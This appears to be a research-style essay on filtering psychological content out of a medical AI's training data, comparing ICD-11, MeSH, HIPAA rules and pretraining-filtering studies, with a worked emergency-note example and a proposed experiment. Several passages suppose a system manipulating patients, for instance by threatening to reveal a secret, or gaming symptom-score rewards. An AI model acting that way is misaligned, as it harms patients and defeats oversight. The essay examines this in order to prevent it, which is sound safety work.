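The ICD manual's text is a separate risk. F45.4 is the code for persistent pain that a doctor attributes mainly to emotional conflict or social problems. A system learns little about people from the code alone, but the manual's definition adds that the patient usually gets much more support and attention as a result. A physiology-only system is supposed to lack this kind of social knowledge. Developers could keep ICD codes in patients' records and still leave the manual out of the training data.

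### What ICD-11 changed

ICD-11 comes much closer to what developers want. Find-A-Code's *Symptoms or signs involving the nervous system* (2025), from a commercial site that reproduces the classification, lists dizziness with headache and poor coordination. Anxiety now has its own symptom code, in a block that another commercial copy, AutoICD API's *Mental or behavioural symptoms, signs or clinical findings (MB20-MB2Y)*, separates from the rest of the symptom chapter. Deleting this block would remove anxiety and keep pain, nausea, fatigue and dizziness.

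Unfortunately, the filter would remove tiredness. ICD-10 treats tiredness as a form of fatigue, but Find-A-Code's *MB22 Symptoms or signs involving motivation or energy* (2026) lists it with hopelessness and low libido, inside the mental block. Fatigue is outside the block, and Find-A-Code's *MG22 Fatigue* (2025) defines it as "A feeling of exhaustion, lethargy, or decreased energy". Few patients could explain how this differs from being tired, so whether the filter kept their complaint would depend on whether they or their clinician called it "tiredness" or "fatigue".

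Some fears would still be included. Find-A-Code's *General symptoms* (2025) lists fear of dying and fear of disease next to fatigue and fever. Fear of dying arguably belongs there, since a sense of doom can be an early warning of anaphylaxis. Fear of disease is harder to justify. ICD-11 has a code for fear of cancer of the nervous system, so if the woman with dizziness were afraid of a brain tumour, her record could include that specific fear as a general symptom.

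Nausea is correctly classed as a physical symptom, but for a questionable reason. Find-A-Code's *Symptoms related to the upper gastrointestinal tract* (2025) groups it with symptoms that presumably come from disorders of the upper digestive tract. That is often wrong for nausea, which can come from migraine or inner-ear disease. The error wouldn't affect the filter, but a system that treated the grouping as a fact about physiology would look for the cause in the wrong organ in those cases.

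These oddities matter less for the WHO's own purposes. According to the WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*, the codes are the main basis for health records and disease statistics, and they also support payment and planning. Statistics are easier to compile when each condition is classified in one place. The WHO's *Clinician Documentation Hub* explains that a concept in ICD-11 has its primary placement in one chapter, although the browser can also show how it relates to others. A statistician comparing dizziness in two countries needs both countries to classify it the same way, but it hardly matters whether it is listed next to headache or hallucinations.

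The same purpose limits what the symptom codes record. The ICD-11 symptom chapter includes less well-defined conditions that have no final diagnosis, according to *Symptoms, signs or clinical findings, not elsewhere classified*, from CISMeF, a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms. Once there is a diagnosis, it tends to replace the symptom. Under American coding rules, for example, hospitals generally don't add a code for a symptom that routinely accompanies the diagnosed disease.

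So ICD-11 could classify the same dizziness in two ways, depending on the woman's diagnosis. If her doctor diagnosed persistent postural-perceptual dizziness, it would be classified as a disease of the ear. If her doctor diagnosed panic disorder, in which dizziness is also common, her illness would go in the chapter on mental disorders. A filter that deleted that chapter would then delete the only code that reflected her dizziness.

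### MeSH and the psychology branch

The Virtual Health Library's MeSH record for *Pain* has three tree numbers, one each under signs and symptoms, psychological phenomena, and nervous system physiology. The effect on a filter depends on how developers handle headings with more than one tree number.

If developers deleted every paper with a heading that appears anywhere in the psychology branches, they would lose the research on pain but keep most of the research on fatigue, nausea and dizziness, which are not listed in those branches. They would also lose papers on lethargy, because the NLM's *Lethargy* (2026) lists it under behaviour as well as under neurological signs, though it is hard to think of a theory of mind that would count lethargy as psychological but not fatigue.

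They could instead delete only the headings that appear nowhere outside psychology. This looks much better at first, because it keeps pain and lethargy but still removes anxiety, which the NLM's *Anxiety* (2026) lists only among the emotions.

But this more lenient rule would also delete nociception. The NLM's *Nociception* (2025) lists it only in the psychology branch. The NLM's *Pain Perception* (2024) places it under pain perception, which is classed as a mental process at the same level as social perception. Nociception can occur without felt pain, so it fits the description of pure physiology better than pain does. Under this rule, a physiology-only system would keep papers on how much pain patients report but lose papers on how their nerves respond to a burn.

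The classification is not consistent. The NLM's *Sensation* (2026) defines sensation as a process in which receptor cells turn stimuli into nerve impulses. That process is about as bodily as nociception, but the entry places sensation under both psychology and physiology.

MeSH placements can also change from year to year. The NLM's *Nociceptive Pain* (2025) lists this kind of pain, which comes from stimulated nerve endings in injured or inflamed tissue, only under signs and symptoms. The tree in the NLM's *Pain Threshold* (2026) also lists it under psychological phenomena and nervous-system physiology. A developer who deleted anything with a psychology placement would have kept papers on nociceptive pain under the 2025 edition and deleted them under the 2026 one. Developers who used MeSH would at least have to stick to one edition and check which terms had moved before updating it.

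Indexers are told to distinguish pain from pain perception, which "takes place in the brain". This note is probably just practical advice for choosing between two similar headings, rather than a theory of pain. Its wording could suggest that pain itself occurs outside the brain, which resembles the view that pain is a condition of the body. But the record for pain calls it an unpleasant sensation that harmful stimuli cause, which doesn't fit that view well.

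MeSH exists to help people find papers. The University of Colorado Denver's *Fatigue* explains that the MeSH hierarchy lets them search at different levels of specificity. Someone who searches for research on sensation should find papers on back pain, whether they start from psychology or from physiology. Listing a heading under an additional branch makes searches more useful and has almost no drawback. But if a filter deletes everything under that branch, it can remove a whole literature.

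MeSH's qualifiers may be its most useful part for developers. Indexers add these labels to a heading to show which aspect of it a paper covers. The NLM's *Dizziness* (2025) includes "physiopathology", "drug therapy" and "psychology" among its qualifiers, so a filter could keep papers on the physiopathology of dizziness and remove those on its psychology. This seems better than deciding whether dizziness as a whole is psychological, since research on it can cover its physiopathology or its psychology.

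Filtering by qualifier would still let some psychology through, because a paper on drug treatment can discuss why patients stop taking their tablets. Even a definition can mention a psychological cause. *Nausea*, from the NLM's NCBI, lists emotional stress as a common cause, along with food poisoning and motion sickness.

### Three definitions of a symptom

Developers could also keep whatever fits a general definition of "symptom". The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), another NLM project, links terms from many medical vocabularies and gives each concept a broad type, such as "Sign or Symptom". According to *Class SIGN-OR-SYMPTOM*, from the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, this type covers both observable manifestations of disease and those that a patient experiences and reports.

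Vomiting and nausea therefore have the same type, although a nurse can see only one of them. The type would not help a developer who wanted to treat reports differently from observations. The Italian researchers, who were trying to express the UMLS types in formal logic, pointed out that medicine traditionally separates signs from symptoms and asked whether the class could be divided. Their own formula still combines the two, defining a member of the class as anything that is either an objective sign or a symptom.

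The Symptom Ontology is a structured vocabulary for biomedical data. In a copy used by the Immune Epitope Database, IEDB's *symptom* defines a symptom as a perceived change "reported by a patient indicative of a disease". This definition requires a report from the patient but not an opinion about the cause. A developer following it could store "nausea: present" and leave out the patient's theory that her new tablets are responsible.

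The Ontology for General Medical Science takes a different approach, which goes back to a 2009 paper by Richard Scheuermann, Werner Ceusters and Barry Smith. They defined a symptom as, roughly, a bodily feature that the patient observes and suspects results from a disease. On this definition, a runner's leg ache after a race is a symptom if she suspects a blood clot, but not if she blames the race.

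That makes some sense in a clinic, because people usually see a doctor about things they think might be wrong with them. It is a poor basis for a filter that removes beliefs, because nothing would count as a symptom without a belief. The Symptom Ontology's definition suits developers better, but they couldn't apply it literally either. The woman's doctor is still trying to find out whether her dizziness indicates a disease, so a filter would have to keep reports before anyone knew whether they met the definition.

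### The psychotherapy-notes rule

American law draws a line that looks more promising than any of these definitions. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives psychotherapy notes special protection by requiring the patient's written permission for most uses. The rule (45 CFR 164.501) defines them as notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyze the conversation in a counseling session and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record.

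The definition of psychotherapy notes excludes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, and test results. It also excludes any summary of the patient's diagnosis, ability to function, treatment plan, symptoms, prognosis or progress. If the woman with dizziness saw a therapist, a summary such as "dizzy most days, moderate anxiety" would not be a psychotherapy note. The therapist's notes on what she said about her marriage would qualify if they were kept separate from the rest of her record.

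This is surprisingly close to keeping the fact that a state occurred and removing what it is about. The US Department of Health and Human Services gives the reason that typically only the therapist who wrote such notes needs them for treatment, which should also encourage developers. If that is right, other doctors can usually manage with the summary.

The rule depends on who wrote a note and where they keep it. The same remark about the woman's marriage is not a psychotherapy note if a family doctor types it into her ordinary record, or if the therapist puts it in the main record. A filter that followed the law exactly would remove very little, because most of what patients tell doctors about their lives is in ordinary notes. It would also keep summaries of purely psychological symptoms, such as hopelessness.

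HIPAA also distinguishes records that identify a patient from those that don't. Once a hospital has properly removed names, exact dates and other identifying details, it can generally share the records without the patient's permission. Removing those details protects the woman's privacy, but a system could still learn from anonymous records how to influence people in general.

### Whether people agree on what is sensitive

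Privacy researchers have also tried to sort records by content. In data segmentation, software tags individual items so that a patient can, for example, share her blood tests without sharing her psychiatric history. Developers of a medical AI built on physiology alone would need a similar way to sort records, so it matters whether the tags match what people would choose.

In 2020, Adela Grando and colleagues tested Consent2Share, an open-source program that grew out of a US government project on data segmentation. They took coded items, such as medications and procedures, from the records of 36 patients with behavioral health conditions. Both the software and health providers classified the items by category, such as mental health, and by whether they were sensitive.

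The software's and the providers' sensitivity classifications agreed for 56.0 percent of the 584 distinct items, partly agreed for 12.8 percent and disagreed for 31.2 percent. In 97.8 percent of the disagreements, the providers classified the item as sensitive and the software did not. A filter with the same tendency would let through much of what its developers wanted to remove. Better lists of codes would presumably resolve some of the disagreements, but someone would have to decide which codes to include.

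Patients' own choices also vary. In a 2013 study by Kelly Caine and Rima Hanania, 30 patients described how they would share their electronic records. None wanted to share everything with every possible recipient, and their choices depended on both the type of information and who would see it. In a 2015 study by Peter Schwartz and colleagues, 105 primary care patients could restrict which staff saw their records. Sixty restricted nothing, and 45 limited access for at least one person.

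So sensitivity depends partly on who sees the information. A woman may be happy for her neurologist to read about her panic attacks but horrified if the receptionist reads the same entry. Information can also be sensitive without being psychological. An HIV test result is very sensitive but contains nothing about what the patient believes or wants. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about a filter for psychological information. People might agree more readily on whether an entry mentions a belief than on whether it is embarrassing, but the studies did not test this.

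### What developers could borrow

For coded records, the best starting point for deciding what to exclude is probably ICD-11's block of mental or behavioural symptoms. Developers would have to make exceptions for tiredness and for coma, which the block lists under consciousness. They would also want to exclude fear of disease, which ICD-11 lists among general symptoms, and decide how to handle diagnosed mental disorders, which have their own chapter.

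Each exception improves the filter but weakens the case for using the WHO's division, because developers who have edited the list can no longer defend it by saying that the WHO wrote it. They would still have a published list with fixed editions, so an outsider could see each change and ask for a reason, which is an advantage over a filter whose criteria only its developers know.

They could take HIPAA's distinction between a summary of symptoms and the contents of a conversation, and apply it to every note regardless of who wrote it. The legal definition does not divide the text of an ordinary note, because it applies to whole notes that are kept separately. Such a note might contain the sentence "sick every morning since she started worrying about the scan". That sentence has no code, heading or legal status of its own, and the words that date the nausea also reveal the worry.

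## Where a training-data filter could draw the line

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete all of "sick every morning since she started worrying about the scan", but one that works on tokens (words or pieces of words) could keep "sick every morning" and delete the rest. One of the most detailed tests of token filters involved medicine, although the researchers were trying to remove medical knowledge rather than keep it.

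### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that knew biology but not medicine. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, which their models were too small to learn. Their definition of medicine, based mostly on medical exam topics, included symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology and neurology, but excluded psychiatry, mental illness and psychology.

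A physiology-only system needs a boundary close to this one, but its developers would keep the side that Rathi and Radford deleted, so they could reuse the method with the two sides swapped. However, the definition is a list of topics, and it doesn't cover what to do when a patient describes a symptom by saying what she fears.

Labeling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford automated it. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Other language models described each feature and judged whether the description was medical, which left about 600 medical features. The labeling then had three steps:

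1. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly.
2. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated at least one of the features at all. Repeating this step picked up whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just "catheter".
3. Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a much smaller and cheaper classifier, which they ran over all the training data.

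The study compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens, but training doesn't teach it to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking leaves sentences intact but lets the model learn something about medical words from their context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), filtering out documents worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Removing tokens worsened them as much as cutting the computing by a factor of more than 7,000.

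The figure of 7,000 is a rough estimate, because it seems to extend a trend line to models smaller than any in the study. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 30 times as much text, which takes only roughly 900 times the computing. It is still clear that filtering became more effective as the models grew and that removing tokens worked better than deleting documents.

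Token filtering has an advantage over deleting whole documents because medical words are so widespread. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier labeled medical, about half of the tokens were nonmedical, so deleting those documents also removed a lot of harmless text. The filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject, and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

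The filtered models sometimes answered medical questions with knowledge from other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, a rare illness caused by a bacterial toxin, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model could draw on psychology because the filter had left it in the training data. A physiology-only system might make the reverse mistake and explain a panic attack as heart disease.

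When Rathi and Radford randomly switched some labels between medical and non-medical, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens. Developers can compensate by deleting anything that looks even slightly medical, since a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, but this lowered performance on everything somewhat.

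Classifiers that learned from labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than those that learned from labels for single words. This result is more encouraging for psychology, where single words would be hard to label.

It is unclear how far this applies to models much larger than 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that such models might learn a subject from a few passages the filter missed, or from examples in a prompt.

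### Other ways to remove a subject

Document filtering has worked in somewhat larger models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning about biological threats. Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen subject) on 300 million tokens of text about such threats.

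But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. The same would happen in a hospital, where doctors would give the system whole notes. A filter on training data doesn't stop a system from using the psychological information in a record it is given, as long as it understands the words.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* when they removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

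Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier following written rules can filter poorly. They gave a language model a written description of forbidden content, and it did best of their classifiers on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to put in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from labeled examples. The definition of psychological content seems at least as subtle.

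Another approach is to let the model learn the unwanted subject in one place and then delete that place. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each model for the subject. Text labeled as unwanted changed only that part, which the researchers set to zero after training. The advantage is that unwanted text without a label also tends to change mainly the reserved part. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million.

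Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Compared with models that predicted other text equally well but were trained without the biology articles, it was worse at predicting biology text, even when the filter had also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5 percent more computing. It might suit psychology, because annotators would certainly miss some psychological material. However, the largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks.

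Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module, which developers can switch off after training. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. A hospital could then keep the psychology module on when using the system to talk to patients and switch it off when using the system to choose treatments. But text on a sensitive subject sometimes also changes the shared part of the model, so switching off the module may not remove everything, which is a weakness if the argument for the system's safety depends on its ignorance of the subject.

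In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They tested how much medical text a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed to be trained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. It needed only 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. When they also repeatedly trained the model to predict medical documents badly, it needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01 percent of the text in its original training.

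These models relearned medicine much faster than the models in *Deep Ignorance* relearned biological threats. This may be partly because a model can learn to predict the style of medical papers before it learns enough facts to answer questions. Relearning matters in medicine even without deliberate misuse, because a hospital might accidentally undo the filter by fine-tuning a physiology-only system on its own notes, which would contain plenty of psychology.

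Glarou and Jaggi's results also show roughly how much filtering damages neighboring subjects. After token filtering, loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right answer, rose by 3.04 on medical questions and 1.01 on biology questions. After document filtering, it rose by 1.27 and 0.44. With both methods, the rise for biology was about a third of the rise for medicine. In a medical record, the description of symptoms is the material closest to psychology, so a psychology filter would probably do most of its accidental damage there.

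### Why psychology is harder to filter than medicine

These experiments removed subjects or languages, and similar filters could probably remove psychology textbooks. But mentions of mental states appear throughout clinical writing, including notes about broken wrists. Doctors write that a patient "denies chest pain" or "refuses surgery", and they describe their own thinking, as in "I suspect a clot". A token filter that treated "denies" as psychological would turn "denies chest pain" into "chest pain".

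Some sentences reveal a state of mind without naming it. "Stopped her tablets after reading the leaflet" describes two actions, but most readers would guess that the leaflet worried her. A filter for medicine can often rely on words such as "catheter", which are rare elsewhere, but a filter for psychology would also have to recognise combinations of ordinary words that reveal nothing about a state of mind on their own.

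O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as using toxic language. A model could learn to reason about beliefs from almost any text about people, though this skill isn't quite a fact or a tendency. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, deleting the most psychological passages might remove facts about depression but leave much of the skill that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

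A medical model might learn about beliefs from records of what patients did, even if a filter caught every sentence that mentioned a belief. Some indirect evidence for this comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models only on games in which nobody gave check. When tested on positions with a check, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks also gave a lot of probability to illegal moves, so they had not fully learned the rule, but they had learned much of how to respond to check.

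Removing tokens can also leak information. If a placeholder replaces every psychological token, a note full of placeholders probably comes from a worried patient. Rathi and Radford found that the internal activity of filtered models could be used to distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as that of unfiltered models, but that neurology and infectious disease were harder to tell apart. A physiology-only system might likewise detect that a patient had said something psychological without distinguishing fear from anger. Developers could leave out the placeholder, but joining the words on either side might create a new meaning.

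Filtering clinical notes achieves little if the same model learns English from novels. Developers would have to filter all of its training data, or train it only on records and scientific papers and accept that it would be worse at understanding ordinary language.

### Five rules and one note

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department writes this about a patient:

> Crushing chest pain for three days, worse on stairs. Nauseated. Terrified it is what killed her father. Has hidden it from her husband.

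The first two sentences suggest that her heart may not be getting enough blood. Her father's death matters because heart disease in a close relative can raise her own risk. The note doesn't say that he had heart disease, but a doctor would infer it from her fear by reasoning about what she believes. She has chest pain and fears it is the same thing that killed him, so she probably thinks he died of a heart attack, and she is probably right.

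Developers could apply at least five rules to this note. A good rule should pass four tests:

1. Developers can state it clearly enough for a stranger to apply.
2. Two annotators working separately would mark nearly the same text.
3. It removes what would help a system manipulate people or game their checks.
4. Patients can bear the medical cost.

The ratings in the table are estimates, because the experiments above didn't try any of these rules on clinical notes.

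| Rule | What is left of the note | Clear? | Agreement | Safety gain | Medical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all reports | Nothing | Mostly | High | Large | Very high |
| Drop psychiatric documents | Everything | Yes | High | Small | Low |
| Keep only coded findings | Chest pain: present, 3 days, worse with exertion. Nausea: present | Yes | Fairly high | Fairly large | Moderate |
| Keep sensations, drop emotions and beliefs by token | Crushing chest pain for three days, worse on stairs. Nauseated. Has hidden it from her husband | No | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
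| Drop first-person narrative | Everything | Yes | High | Small | Low to moderate |
| No filter | Everything | Yes | Complete | None | None |

**Dropping all patient reports** gives the strongest assurance that the system hasn't learned from what patients say. The system would still have heart tracings, blood tests and scans, which detect many heart attacks. The rule is easy to state except in borderline cases. For example, a doctor checks for tenderness by pressing on the body, but relies on the patient to say whether it hurts.

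Filtering patients' descriptions of their symptoms out of the training data would do too much medical harm in a system that diagnoses patients. In unstable angina, the heart muscle gets too little blood, but blood tests show no damage and the heart tracing can be normal between attacks. The patient's description of her pain might be the only sign of danger. The filter makes more sense for a system that designs drugs or studies cells, whose developers would lose little by leaving out patients' words.

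**Dropping psychiatric documents** is the rule most similar, of the five, to the filters that researchers have tested. Hospitals already label records by department, so annotators would rarely disagree about which ones to remove. The rule would remove therapy notes and psychiatric interviews, which probably contain the most detailed accounts of what individual patients believe and how clinicians change those beliefs. It would do little harm in most of medicine, though the training data would include fewer patients whose chest pain came from panic.

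The rule would not remove the note about the woman with chest pain, because an emergency doctor wrote it. A system could still learn from millions of similar notes what people hide when they are frightened, and from whom. The rule would be useful as an easy first step, but developers could not reasonably claim that the resulting system had learned no psychology.

A filter could keep only coded findings. The best argument for this rule is that developers can read the whole list of permitted codes before training starts. Because the filter excludes everything else, they don't have to rely on a classifier to recognise psychology in free text. In this case, the codes would preserve most of the evidence for a heart problem and remove the fear and the secret.

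They would also lose the father's death unless someone recorded it separately. A clinician could ask the woman how he died and enter "father: heart attack at 52", which would be better evidence than her fear. For old records, though, a coder would have to guess the cause of death from her fear or leave it out. Coders also miss findings, as the studies of physicians and general practitioners showed, so they could agree on the rule and still assign different codes. And a system rewarded for lower symptom scores could still learn to lower them by changing how patients answer.

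**A filter could keep sensations and drop emotions and beliefs, token by token.** In theory, this rule keeps the most medical content for the amount of psychology it removes. It would keep "crushing", which many code lists would lose, and it treats sensations differently from beliefs, as the arguments about manipulation suggest developers should.

The sentence about the father shows the problem. There are three obvious ways to edit it:

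- Deleting the whole sentence removes the family history.
- Deleting only "Terrified" leaves "it is what killed her father". Her fear has become a statement of fact, and the system would learn from it as though the doctor had confirmed that she had the same disease.
- Replacing the sentence with "fear: severe" follows the rule of keeping the fact that a state occurred and removing what it is about. It gives an accurate account of her state but loses her father.

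A better edit would be "father: dead, cause not recorded". This is true whether or not her fear is justified, because the original sentence presupposes that something killed him. But a filter that only deletes tokens can't produce this edit. Someone would have to rewrite the sentence or use a separate program that models fear well enough to do so. Developers would then have to worry about that program's model of people, although its job would be much narrower than the medical system's.

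Annotators could disagree over the sentence about her husband. A strict annotator would keep it because hiding something is an action, but another would delete it because people hide things to prevent others from knowing them. It is also the sentence most useful for manipulating her, since a system could threaten to tell her husband or offer to keep her secret. The rule would have to name secrets explicitly, and probably also promises, lies and threats.

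A filter could **drop first-person narrative**, including patients' diaries, health forum posts and interview transcripts, in which people explain at length what they think and why. This rule is easy to automate by searching for words such as "I" and "my". It would also protect some patients' privacy, and clinicians' summaries would preserve many of the symptoms.

But the rule depends on grammar, so it could treat two records with the same medical and psychological content in opposite ways. It keeps the whole note about chest pain because the doctor wrote it without "I". If a nurse had typed the woman's own words, "I've had this crushing pain for three days", the filter would have deleted the symptom. It would also delete a doctor's "I suspect a clot" unless developers made an exception for clinicians.

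Coded findings look like the best choice for a system that diagnoses patients, if clinicians separately record facts such as how a patient's father died. Developers could also remove psychiatric documents from any textbooks and papers they use. The token rule would be more attractive if programs could reliably rewrite sentences instead of cutting words from them.

### The case for no filter

A developer could reasonably reject all five rules. Every rule that removes a lot of psychology also removes some evidence about disease, which is certain to harm some patients. The safety benefit depends on the system not learning psychology, which is hard to guarantee.

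Marosi and Antal provide the strongest evidence for this view. They filtered nearly all documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, which left it much worse at Rust. When they continued training on unfiltered text, the model closed half the gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their chess experiments, relearning took less training as models improved at everything else. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that models need less training to regain it as they improve.

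An unfiltered system might also be safer in some ways. If it understood that the woman was terrified and keeping a secret, it could warn her doctor that she might play down her pain or go home too early. Filtering could also make the system harder to control. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with document filtering were bad at learning to refuse medical questions while still answering others. Models trained with token removal learned to do this better than unfiltered ones, so the problem may be limited to cruder filters.

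Developers who chose no filter could instead restrict what the system does. For example, they could let it suggest diagnoses but not talk to patients, and they could avoid ever rewarding it for lower symptom scores. These restrictions would directly limit its opportunities to manipulate people, whatever it knew.

The case against filters is weaker if the system stays under its developers' control. Much of the evidence on relearning concerns someone who deliberately retrains a model on the missing subject. A hospital system whose developers don't allow fine-tuning has no such user, and a filter may delay relearning long enough to be useful. But restrictions can fail, especially if people gradually relax them. So a lot depends on whether a filter reduces a medical model's ability to reason about beliefs, and by how much.

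### An experiment to compare the rules

Researchers could test this with models of about a billion parameters, roughly the size that Glarou and Jaggi used. They would train one model under each of the five rules and one with no filter, using anonymised hospital records and biomedical papers but no novels or general web pages. For each rule, they would also train a control model on data with the same amount of text deleted at random. Any model may get worse with less training data, and the controls would show how much of the change came from removing psychology in particular.

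**Annotator agreement.** Before any training, two doctors would separately mark what each rule deletes from several hundred notes. The percentage of tokens on which they agree would be misleading, because most tokens in a note are plainly not psychological. A better measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each doctor deletes 10 percent of tokens and they agree on 90 percent overall. Two people deleting 10 percent at random would agree on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. Each doctor would have deleted only half the tokens the other deleted. Given how much label errors weakened Rathi and Radford's filter, a rule with a kappa this low would probably not be worth training a filter on.

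To measure diagnostic accuracy, the researchers would compare each model's diagnoses with those doctors reached after follow-up. They should report results for illnesses with a confirming test, such as most heart attacks, separately from results for those without one, such as vestibular migraine, because an average could hide a large loss of accuracy in the second group. They should also include notes like the one about chest pain, in which an important fact is expressed as part of an emotion or a belief. They would test each model on every note twice, once with the filter used on its training data and once in full, since doctors in a hospital would probably give it the full version.

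To test whether they can reason about beliefs, the models would answer questions about short stories. In one, a nurse moves a patient's tablets from a drawer to a shelf while she is asleep. One question asks where the patient will look for the tablets when she wakes up, and another asks where they are. A model that gets only the second question right can follow the story but not the patient's belief. The researchers should also test directly whether a model can tell how to influence a patient, for example by asking which of two phrasings of a question would lead her to report less pain. A model might learn this without being able to reason about beliefs.

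Models this small might fail the belief questions even without a filter. Rathi and Radford's smaller unfiltered models were too weak on medical exams to show any effect. The researchers could get a more sensitive result by measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer, as Glarou and Jaggi did. If the unfiltered model still did no better than chance, they would need a larger one.

**Relearning after fine-tuning.** The researchers would then train each filtered model on ordinary, unfiltered notes and count how many tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model on the belief questions. A low number could mean that the model had already learned most of the skill, or only that the skill was easy. Marosi and Antal separated these possibilities in chess by comparing the real rule with a fake one, made by consistently swapping the names of the moves. Models trained from scratch learned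 both rules equally quickly. Models already trained on everything except replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the fake rule as for the real one, so they must already have learned something about the real one.

A fake rule for beliefs could have every character look for an object one place further along a fixed list than where she last saw it. If a model trained on coded findings learned the real rule no faster than the fake one, the filter would have kept it from learning much about beliefs. If it learned the real rule ten times faster, it would already have learned most of the skill from the codes, and developers would be giving up the woman's family history for very little protection.
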